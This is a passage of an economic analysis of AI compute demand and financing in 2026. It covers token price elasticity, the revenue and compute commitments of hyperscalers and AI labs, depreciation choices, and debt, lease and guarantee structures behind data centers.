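Here *p* is the probability of an error and *r* is what the error would cost. Suppose a task takes $1 of computing and carries $4 of expected losses from errors. An 80 percent cut in token prices lowers the full cost by only 16 percent, from $5 to $4.20. Demand for tokens in that task will respond weakly unless the company spends its savings on extra checking that makes errors rarer. Cheaper tokens will raise demand more in work where mistakes are harmless or easy to catch, while demand in other work depends more on better models.

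### What estimates of the elasticity show

The OpenRouter study finds demand inelastic overall. Companies with critical tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists and developers running automated jobs move to cheap ones. It also finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox, because people used certain very cheap, fast models for far more tasks and consumed more tokens as a result. But people can use more tokens without spending more, and only more spending would help pay for data centers. Comparing models can also hide how much price matters. Expensive models are often better, so their popularity doesn't show what would happen if the same model became cheaper.

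*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tries to solve this problem with a statistical method meant to isolate price changes unrelated to demand. In one version, a 10 percent price cut raises tokens per request by only 1.2 percent. In another, the same cut lowers them by 1.9 percent, but that version uses a combination of data that failed a standard check. The study concludes that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. It also measures only the length of each request, so demand could still be elastic if lower prices brought many more requests, as the argument about new tasks implies.

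Google's totals don't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on how fast prices kept falling. At one of the rates measured earlier, 70 percent a year, a sevenfold rise in volume would imply an elasticity of about 1.6 if falling prices caused all the growth, and revenue would be growing. At another, 90 percent a year, the elasticity would be about 0.8, and revenue would be shrinking. Both estimates attribute to price any growth that came from new users or better models, so the true response to price is probably smaller.

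### Free, repeated and subsidized tokens

A token count is better evidence of demand when someone has chosen to pay for the tokens, and no one has for much of Google's volume. When a company adds an AI summary to a free product, its token count rises even if nobody asked for the summary. The tokens may still earn money by keeping people on pages with ads, but the amount is hard to separate from what those pages earned before. Rijo quotes Pichai as saying that the plan for AI in Search is to build the experience first, "followed by monetization."

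Repeated text inflates paid volumes too. Many sellers charge much less when a model rereads recent text from a temporary store, or cache. The agent in the earlier example read 2.55 million tokens, which would cost $12.75 at Opus 4.7's full price. With a 90 percent discount on everything it reread, the bill would be about $1.70. As agents take on longer tasks, rereading makes up more of the count, and revenue grows more slowly than volume.

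Customers usually pay for reasoning tokens but often don't see them, and a model can produce more tokens without being more useful. Counts from different labs also aren't strictly comparable, because each lab splits text into tokens differently.

Subscriptions make demand look stronger than it would be at full price. On a flat monthly plan, extra tokens cost the user nothing, so people keep using the service until more of it is worthless to them or they hit a limit. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* shows how far flat fees can differ from full prices. The creator of OpenClaw, a program for running agents, ran up the $1.3 million bill through his work with AI coding agents. OpenAI let OpenClaw's 3.2 million users run agents on a $23 monthly subscription. Anthropic barred its own subscribers from doing so because it judged that flat fees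 could not cover the cost of computing.

Sellers have since begun to withdraw these subsidies. According to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, OpenAI started charging for Codex by the token instead of by the message in April 2026, and Anthropic's business customers have been discovering a similar change as they renew their contracts. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, also planned to switch to usage-based billing in June. These changes should make future token counts a better guide to what customers will pay for.

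They also give employers a reason to cap their budgets. If a company allows each engineer $500 of tokens a month, an 80 percent price cut lets the engineer use five times as many, but the seller earns the same amount, which is an elasticity of 1. If most customers set budgets this way, volume could keep breaking records while revenue grew only as fast as new customers arrived or managers approved larger budgets.

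### Cheaper models and more efficient chips

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the labs can charge for tasks that do not need the best model. This is because cloud companies can compete to offer the same open-weight model, and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. Proprietary models can also undercut the leading models. In May 2026 the coding tool Cursor charged $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for its own Composer 2.5, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.7.

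If half of all tokens moved from an expensive model to one at a tenth of the price, the average price would fall 45 percent, and total volume would have to rise 82 percent to keep revenue unchanged. The OpenRouter study suggests that the shift would be uneven. An hour of a programmer's time is worth far more than a few dollars of tokens, so a company may be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer errors. It has less reason to pay more for a model that sorts routine emails.

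Open-weight models threaten the labs more than the owners of data centers, because these models also run on rented chips. But the owners are still at risk, because labs provide a large part of their rental income, and a lab that earns less will eventually train less or raise less money.

A chip's hourly revenue is the price of a token multiplied by the number it produces in an hour. If better software lets a chip produce five times as many tokens and the price falls 80 percent, the chip earns as much as before, as long as customers buy the extra output. Pichai reports that Google cut the cost of responses in AI Mode, its conversational search service, to the lowest level since launch while adding more advanced features. Savings like these let a company serve more customers when chips are scarce, but would leave more chips idle in a glut.

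### Shortages as evidence of demand

Sellers are turning customers away, which weighs against all these reasons for caution. In July 2026 Pichai said that Google was still "supply constrained" and that existing cloud customers were using over 50 percent more than they had committed to buy. GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to Copilot's $10 plan in April. In October Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its smallest model. Google didn't explain the change, but a plausible reason is to save scarce computing power for paying customers. When supply is short, token counts understate what people would buy at current prices.

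Compute can run short at current prices because AI is being sold below cost. Google's free accounts and Copilot's $10 plan show that people want a great deal of AI when it is free or cheap, but shortages in such services are the least informative about demand at prices that would cover costs. Some of the scarcity also comes from the labs' own training and research, which use the same chips without bringing in sales.

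Metered use is stronger evidence of demand, because customers pay more when they use more. Google's API traffic doubled between April and October 2026, a rate of about 40 percent a quarter, while other sellers were withdrawing subsidies. Some of that growth may have come from customers leaving those sellers, and Google may have won part of it with lower prices. Still, growth that fast is hard to explain without a large and growing demand for tokens that people are willing to pay for.

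Such demand makes it likely that data centers opening now will find customers. It is weaker evidence for those just starting construction, which will open in a market with much more capacity and will need good prices for years afterward.

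## What company accounts show about revenue and returns

Revenue figures are needed to tell whether rising token volume makes up for falling prices. 樊 reports that token volume on Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models, reached nearly 17 times its year-earlier level in the third quarter of 2026. Spending by a group of 500 large customers grew nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, Bedrock's revenue also rose nearly sevenfold, even though it earned about 60 percent less per token.

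Other companies' accounts also show customers spending far more on AI than a year ago, but it is harder to tell whether they spend enough to cover the building costs.

### The hyperscalers' cash

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more on long-lived assets in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. The table uses figures from Fitzgerald and 樊, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capex | Planned capex, 2026 | Cloud revenue (growth in a year) | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
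|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 | 46.0 (39%) | at most 45 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | 30.7 (103%) | about 42 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 | 33.2 (48%) | at most 64 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | – | 32.8 | −2.1 |

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so adding capex back to free cash flow gives Alphabet's operating cash flow. For Amazon and Microsoft, the same sum gives only an upper limit, because their capex figures include leased equipment that they pay for over time.

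Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than they took in. The European Central Bank also found that free cash flow turned negative this year for most American hyperscalers, according to Croucher. Over the past twelve months the four still had a combined surplus of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. One-off costs explain only part of the change. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, but its free cash flow would have been negative by almost $4 billion even without it. Microsoft's surplus was partly due to late deliveries from suppliers, but it would have been more than $13 billion even if the company had spent the extra $5 billion it had planned for the quarter.

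A builder pays for a data center before earning anything from it, so negative free cash flow doesn't mean that the investment has failed. But the builder needs savings or outside money until the income arrives. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Spending on AI has started to bring in income. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses took in $110 billion in the third quarter, 56 percent more than a year earlier. Their growth averaged 27 percent in the same quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). Amazon's and Google's cloud units keep more than a third of their revenue as operating profit. However, some of Google's growth comes from one-time sales of its own AI chips rather than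 from renting them out, which brings in money every year.

A rough test of the return is to compare this growth with the revenue the spending requires. By the capital-charge formula used earlier, the $416 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2025 requires about $193 billion of extra revenue a year, assuming a 12 percent return and a 50 percent cash margin. The three clouds' annualized revenue rose by $157 billion, which is fairly close, especially since it excludes Oracle and anything AI adds to advertising. But this comparison attributes all cloud growth to AI, and by the same formula this year's spending requires nearly twice as much new revenue as last year's.

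Meta has no large cloud business, so its investment has to pay off mainly through advertising. Its revenue rose 26 percent, but its operating profit, excluding $9.9 billion of legal costs, rose only about 11 percent because its other costs grew faster than revenue. Meta told investors that its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" but that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

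Nvidia is the clearest winner so far. Its revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. This is weak evidence of demand for AI, because most of that revenue is capital spending by the companies building data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, less than a quarter of Nvidia's. The two amounts need not match, since chips work for several years and also run search engines, advertising systems and other companies' models. Still, much of what Nvidia has sold will pay off only if the businesses that use it bring in far more revenue.

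### What the labs earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in an S-1 registration statement before it listed its shares in November. Its third-quarter figures are unaudited, but the company is legally responsible for them. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people familiar with them.

The table shows revenue in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and OpenAI's come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is calculated from its reported growth of 18 percent in the second quarter.

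| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 75% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

The comparison flatters Anthropic somewhat. It counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

These amounts are earned revenue, but the labs more often quote annualized revenue, which is usually higher. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculated this by scaling 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges up to a year. Its earned revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Both figures can be right, because October sales were far above the year's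 average. But Anthropic would earn $81 billion in a year only if customers kept buying at October's pace for twelve months.

Annualized revenue shows a slowdown sooner than quarterly revenue does. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and below its plans, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If sales stay at that level through December, OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. The company could then correctly report that quarterly revenue grew 25 percent, although sales had not grown since September.

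In November the chip research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of AI chip spending, mainly because funding had become scarcer and the labs' net new annualized revenue (the amount by which annualized revenue rises over a period) had grown more slowly in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026). The accounts of the two largest labs support the claim about revenue only in part. The labs' combined growth rate fell, but they added $8.7 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, compared with $7.8 billion in the second. Anthropic added less than in the second quarter, while OpenAI added more.

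The slowdown is clearer in October and November, when OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow. Anthropic's October figure was about 19 percent above its average pace in the third quarter. That implies growth of roughly 9 percent a month, down from nearly 14 percent between the second quarter and the third. The two measures are defined differently, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Part of this is competition between the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's weaker third quarter to unpopular model releases and a strong rival from OpenAI, and expected growth to recover. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's revenue growth stalled after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Data center owners need total demand to grow, so customers switching between labs would matter little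 to them. But Landymore also reports that OpenAI's customers haven't increased their spending, which would be a problem for the owners if the same is true across the industry.

### What the labs spend

Anthropic's accounts show that a lab can sell tokens for much more than it spends on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, so 52 percent of revenue remained after computing costs. Gross margin, the more usual measure, subtracts only the cost of serving customers. The $5.6 billion seems to include training as well, so Anthropic's gross margin could be higher than 52 percent, depending on what else it counts as a cost of sales.

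Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice for much more than it pays under its long contracts. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, mostly because notes that convert into its shares rose in value. That rise took no cash out of the company, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

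Price cuts had little effect on Anthropic's revenue. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other changes, mainly heavier use, must have added about $6 billion.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position than Anthropic. Its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion after adjustments, while *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a figure of $13.5 billion. On the adjusted figure, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. It is probably behind Anthropic partly because so many people use ChatGPT for free. In August, its advertising business was on course to bring in only $1 billion a year, according to Landymore.

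Anthropic's greatest risk is its spending commitments. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, and Anthropic expects the cumulative amount due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. To keep bringing in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of more than $230 billion a year, nearly three times October's annual pace.

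Anthropic has reason to sign such contracts, since long-term capacity is cheaper than the short-term capacity that hurt its third-quarter results. But the contracts replace a cost it could cut with one it can't. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some of them require the company to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, while its customers can leave at any time. So far, though, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

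### Spreading the cost of a chip

Hyperscalers can report healthy profits while their cash runs down because accountants spread the price of a chip over its expected life, rather than counting it all as an expense when the company pays. Each year's share is called depreciation, and it is smaller when the expected life is longer.

Suppose a company buys $30 billion of chips that bring in $12 billion a year after power and other running costs. The table shows its accounts, in billions of dollars, under three assumptions about how long the chips last.

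| Years of depreciation | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit in years 1–3 | Value on the books after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

The chips and the cash are the same in every row. If the chips become worthless after three years, a company that planned on six will have reported $21 billion of profit and must then write off $15 billion. That leaves $6 billion, the same total as on the three-year schedule. If the chips keep earning $12 billion a year for six years, total profit is $42 billion on all three schedules. The assumed life affects only the timing of reported profit. This is serious during a boom because most of the chips are new and investors are judging the early years.

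Alphabet's depreciation could rise substantially if its equipment doesn't last as long as the company assumes. It generally expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, and they made up about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter. If that share holds for the roughly $200 billion it plans to spend in 2026, it will buy about $130 billion of this equipment. A full year's depreciation on that would be about $22 billion over six years, $26 billion over five or $43 billion over three. Shortening the assumed life from six years to three would therefore double the annual expense, adding about $22 billion. That is about half of Google Cloud's operating profit at its current yearly pace, although many of the servers run Google's other businesses.

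Critics say the industry's accounts overstate its profits by amounts like this. If the economist Storm is right that chips become obsolete in two or three years, a six-year depreciation schedule will have charged only a third to a half of their cost by then. Defenders reply that older chips still earn rent. At the prices that Carpinelli and colleagues found in October 2025, the rent on a rack of Nvidia chips could fall by 97 percent before the owner would save money by switching it off. Anthropic's accounts, which are more recent, also support the defenders. They show that in the third quarter the company paid a high premium for computing at short notice, which mostly has to come from existing machines.

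Both sides can be right, because a chip can stay in use for six years and still lose most of its value in three. If its rent falls by 40 percent a year, the owner collects 82 percent of the six-year total in the first three years. Spreading the chip's cost evenly over six years would charge only half of it in that time, so early profits would look too high even if the chip did last six years. Today's rents don't show how fast rents will fall, because the shortage is holding them up. Better evidence would be several years of rents for the same chip model in a market with spare capacity.

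Companies' recent changes to the assumed lifetimes of their assets concern buildings more than chips. Microsoft said in July that it would extend the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25 (Subhani, 2026, *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*), and Amazon claimed that it could earn money from its computing campuses for more than 30. For every $10 billion of buildings, Microsoft's change lowers yearly depreciation from $667 million to $400 million and raises reported profit by the difference, without bringing in any cash. The longer lifetime may well be justified, since land, power and cooling can serve several generations of chips, but it is not evidence that the chips will last longer.

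Depreciation also starts only when equipment goes into service, so much of what the hyperscalers bought this year isn't yet an expense in their accounts. Its depreciation will reduce profits in 2027 and 2028, whatever happens to demand.

### Backlog and the two big tenants

Cloud companies answer doubts about future demand by pointing to their backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Microsoft's backlog reached $677 billion in the third quarter, up 73 percent from a year earlier. In the autumn of 2025, according to S&P Global, backlogs were $455 billion at Oracle, $200 billion at Amazon's cloud unit and $155 billion at Google's.

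Much of this depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle's backlog more than tripled in the quarter it reported in September 2025, largely because of deals with AI companies. One was a commitment from OpenAI worth $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, roughly a year of that business's revenue at its current pace. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts between Anthropic and suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that amount.

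Backlog is therefore better evidence of the labs' expected sales than of their customers' commitments. When Anthropic signs a ten-year contract with a cloud company, that company's backlog grows even if no software firm or bank has committed to buying Anthropic's tokens beyond the next month.

If a lab couldn't pay, the clause against canceling would protect the cloud company only up to the amount the lab had left. The cloud company would lose any unpaid bills and need another tenant. Suppose the lab paid $30 billion a year for capacity that costs $24 billion a year, nearly all of it depreciation and other expenses that continue after the lab leaves. In a shortage, the cloud company might find a new tenant at the same rent and lose only a few months' income. If rents had fallen by 30 percent, it would collect $21 billion a year, and its yearly profit of $6 billion would become a loss of $3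 billion. It would also still owe its own suppliers. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion in future purchases.

Much would depend on why the lab failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing capacity and could take over some of OpenAI's. If customers overall bought less AI than both labs had planned for, both might try to shed capacity at once, when no one else wanted it.

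Jessica Wachter, a finance professor and former chief economist of the American securities regulator, thinks worries about the spending are probably overblown. She argues in Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) that revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI already proves that people will pay, and that the labs are the hyperscalers' customers. Her argument is strongest for data centers that already exist, which is how she frames it. It fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay twice the commitments due over the next year without any revenue. OpenAI is trying to raise at most $20 billion, which would cover less than six months of adjusted losses at the third-quarter rate. Its revenue has stopped growing since Wachter spoke in August.

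### How much of the revenue comes from AI

Large technology companies don't report sales and costs for AI separately. Microsoft sells AI through Azure and inside its office software. Google Cloud's revenue includes ordinary storage and databases as well as AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of the company's older cloud services. If so, AI brings in some revenue that looks unrelated to it. But some of these customers might have moved to the cloud without AI, so attributing all their spending on older services to AI could overstate its effect.

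AI spending is just as hard to isolate in company accounts as AI revenue. Amazon's capital spending was $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud unit, but that unit also builds ordinary data centers.

Adding up companies' AI revenue overstates the total because the same dollar appears in several sets of accounts. In the second quarter, Anthropic's customers paid it $11.6 billion, and it spent $5.6 billion on computing. Cloud companies recorded any of that money they received for renting out computing as their own revenue. An analyst who added this revenue to Anthropic's would count up to $17.2 billion of AI sales, although users had paid only $11.6 billion.

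Meta's return is the hardest to measure. Better AI can choose ads that people are more likely to click, and Meta then charges advertisers more. But its revenue would have grown somewhat without the new data centers, as it had for years. To learn how much AI adds, Meta would have to keep some users on its older systems and compare what advertisers pay to reach each group, but its public accounts contain no such comparison.

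## Debt, leases and guarantees behind the data centers

Until this year, the hyperscalers could pay for most of their data centers out of profits. In the third quarter, three of the four largest spent more than their businesses brought in, and they now borrow heavily. Smaller companies without such profits also borrow, and their lenders often rely on a hyperscaler's promise to rent the data centers they build.

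Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing this year by October. Lichtenberg, citing Federal Reserve figures, reports that such debt's share of borrowing by investment-grade nonfinancial companies (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) rose from less than 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent. Google sold a 100-year bond in February. Hyperscalers now account for nearly 8 percent of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026).

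Officials became concerned about data center debt only recently. In February the Fed's economists were still more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). In November the Fed's Financial Stability Report included a section on data center borrowing for the first time.

### Three official counts

In November, the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England all published estimates of what the big technology companies have promised to pay.

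| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven plus Anthropic | Hyperscalers |
| What the total includes | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Those commitments plus ordinary debt |
| Total | Over $3 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Over $4 trillion |

The Fed's total consists of more than $1 trillion in signed leases that have not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when the asset comes into use. These leases will therefore go onto the companies' balance sheets over the next few years as sites open, even if everything goes well.

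Anthropic probably accounts for most of the gap between the Fed's and the ECB's totals. The company reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in its stock market filing. If the amount was similar at the end of June, when the ECB's count stops, it would explain nearly all of the $1 trillion gap. The two central banks also used different methods, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the match may be partly luck.

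Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England total that is closer to the Fed's than it looks. The seven companies in the Fed's figures have about $800 billion of ordinary debt, which together with their commitments comes to at least $3.8 trillion.

These totals don't measure debt in the usual sense, and the Fed warns that its own figures are not directly comparable with debt. The Fed would count a promise to pay $3 billion a year for 15 years as a $45 billion commitment, but at an interest rate of 5 percent the promise is worth only $31 billion today. A loan, by contrast, appears at the amount still owed, without future interest. The Fed also counts guarantees at the most they could cost, and some of the contracts it includes are for things like electricity, which any large business buys.

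The ECB's total also counts linked commitments separately. Anthropic has committed to pay Google for computing, and Google has committed to pay suppliers for equipment, some of which will serve Anthropic. Both commitments are binding, and Google would still owe its suppliers if Anthropic failed. But the same customer payments can fund both, so AI companies do not need to earn $4 trillion from users to cover $4 trillion of commitments.

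Estimates of new borrowing differ for similar reasons. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds. The Fed's share is 31 percent because the Bank leaves out chipmakers and data center operators, and apparently compares the hyperscalers with all companies, including banks. The Fed's $680 billion covers more borrowers and more kinds of debt, but it still misses part of the market because many private loans leave no public record.

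### What happens if Meta leaves Hyperion

Hyperion, the Louisiana data center that Meta will rent, shows how a commitment can work like a debt without being recorded as one. Beignet, the project company that Blue Owl's funds and Meta own, raised about nine-tenths of the cost by selling $27 billion of A+ rated bonds, and its owners' money covers the rest. With no other protection, the bondholders would be at risk if the campus lost more than a tenth of its value.

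Meta protects the bondholders in two ways. First, it will pay rent that covers the interest and repayments. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it said the leases would initially run for four years, with options to extend. Because the bonds last much longer than that, Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and has a cap. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the guarantee at $28 billion and adds that Meta records no liability for it. American accounting rules require a company to record such a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay.

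Suppose Beignet repays the $27 billion in equal yearly installments over twenty years, at the bonds' yield of 6.58 percent. Each installment is about $2.5 billion, and after four years Beignet still owes $24 billion. If Meta leaves then and the campus is worth $24 billion or more, a sale repays the lenders and Meta owes nothing. If the campus is worth $15 billion and the agreed amount equals the remaining debt, Meta pays $9 billion and the lenders are still repaid in full.

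Meta would be in almost the same position if it had borrowed the $24 billion itself, sold the campus for $15 billion and paid off the rest of the loan. This is why the ECB calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms." The main difference is how they appear in the accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements add leverage and make risks harder to see, while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings and share valuations.

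Bondholders are most exposed if Meta leaves after the guarantee ends. On the same repayment schedule, Beignet would still owe about $8 billion by then. A 16-year-old campus might still be worth that much for its land, buildings and power connections, so the risk to bondholders is mostly that Meta becomes unable to pay. Even so, they demanded a high yield for bonds with such a good rating.

The guarantee is more dangerous for Meta than for its lenders. Meta is most likely to leave the campus if it has far more computing power than it needs. Other technology companies would probably have too much as well, so few would want to buy a 2-gigawatt site, and its price would be low just when Meta had to make up the difference. Meta could easily afford one such payment, but several at once during a slump in its own business would be harder.

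### Borrowing against chips

The neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda have pledged their AI chips as security for loans, as the newsletter materialtech describes. Neoclouds don't have a large advertising business to offer lenders instead. If a neocloud stops paying, its lender can take the chips and sell them. But chips lose value quickly and are hard to sell when everyone has too many, so the lender relies first on the neocloud's contracts with its customers.

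An invented example shows how the two protections work together. A neocloud buys $1 billion of chips. It pays $200 million itself and borrows $800 million at 10 percent, to be repaid in equal installments over five years. A customer signs a three-year contract that leaves the neocloud $300 million a year after running costs. The loan costs $211 million a year, so the neocloud has $89 million left over each year until the contract ends.

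When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes $366 million. If it finds a new customer at 70 percent of the old net income, it earns $210 million a year, almost exactly the annual loan payments. At 60 percent, it falls $31 million short each year. It can cover the gap with earlier profits if it has kept them, but a fast-growing company has usually spent them on more chips. If it defaults, the lender's loss depends on what the chips sell for.

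A chipmaker can take over much of this risk by guaranteeing the chips' resale value, which makes lenders more willing to lend and helps the chipmaker sell more chips. The table shows what happens if the neocloud in the example defaults when its contract ends, with and without a guarantee that the chips will be worth at least $350 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Resale price of the chips | Lender's loss without guarantee | Chipmaker's payment under guarantee | Lender's loss with guarantee |
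|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 116 | 100 | 16 |
| 100 | 266 | 250 | 16 |

The guarantee moves most of the loss from the lender to the chipmaker but doesn't reduce the total. Used chips are cheap when there are too many of them, which is also when customers stop ordering new ones. A chipmaker with many such guarantees would therefore lose new sales and pay out on old ones at the same time.

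Longer customer contracts would make the lending safer. With a five-year contract at the same income, the neocloud in the example could repay the whole loan before it had to find a new customer, and the resale price would hardly matter. One of CoreWeave's loans is worrying because it runs about two years longer than the average contract behind it. Nvidia's promise to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell removes some of this risk, but it makes CoreWeave's lenders depend on Nvidia as well.

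Guarantees and long leases may leave a large company with a smaller one's losses. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes this as one of the Fed's main concerns.

### When suppliers pay their customers

Circular financing can make demand look larger than it is. In November 2025 Nvidia announced it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

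Suppose both companies invest the full amount and Microsoft spends half of Anthropic's $30 billion on Nvidia chips. Microsoft's backlog rises by $30 billion, and Nvidia's sales eventually rise by $15 billion. Neither company subtracts its investment in Anthropic from its sales, because accountants treat buying shares as exchanging one asset for another. But Nvidia has paid out $10 billion to get $15 billion in orders, and the two companies together have provided half of the money Anthropic needs for its Azure bill. The other $15 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

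Treating the $30 billion as proof of what AI users will pay would therefore overstate the amount. The ECB makes the same criticism of chipmakers that finance their customers' purchases, because demand then depends partly on the chipmakers' decisions to lend or invest.

Owning shares in AI companies can also make profits look better. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic. When investors value Anthropic more highly, both companies report a gain as "other income" without receiving any cash. If Anthropic's value fell, they would report a loss, and Anthropic might also find it harder to raise money to pay its cloud bills.

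Defenders compare such deals with car loans, arguing that carmakers lend to their customers and no one doubts that demand for cars is real. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, adds that these investments are a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

The size of the investments mostly supports those who defend circular financing. Large cloud companies and chip designers have invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud startups over the years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter alone. If each dollar invested led to two dollars of orders, as in the Anthropic deal, circular financing would account for about three months of their spending, which is far too little to explain the boom.

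Whether a particular deal is sound depends on how much the AI lab later earns from customers. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026, more than the entire Azure commitment, although it has many other bills to pay. Its suppliers' early money seems to have helped build a real business. OpenAI still loses money, so it pays some of its suppliers with investors' money. These deals also differ from a car loan because a car buyer usually has a salary from somewhere else, whereas an AI lab has to repay its backers by selling what their equipment produces.

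### How far credit has tightened

The strongest reason not to worry about the debt is that the largest borrowers are very rich. The hyperscalers' businesses bring in about $600 billion a year before capital spending. If they stopped building, they could pay off the $800 billion of ordinary debt at the Fed's seven companies in 16 months, without help from Nvidia or Broadcom. Barr says he worries less about direct losses because the debt behind the boom is still limited.

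A company can stop spending on new projects, but it still has to pay for the leases and take-or-pay contracts it has already signed. In a slump, its fixed costs would keep rising for a while as new sites opened.

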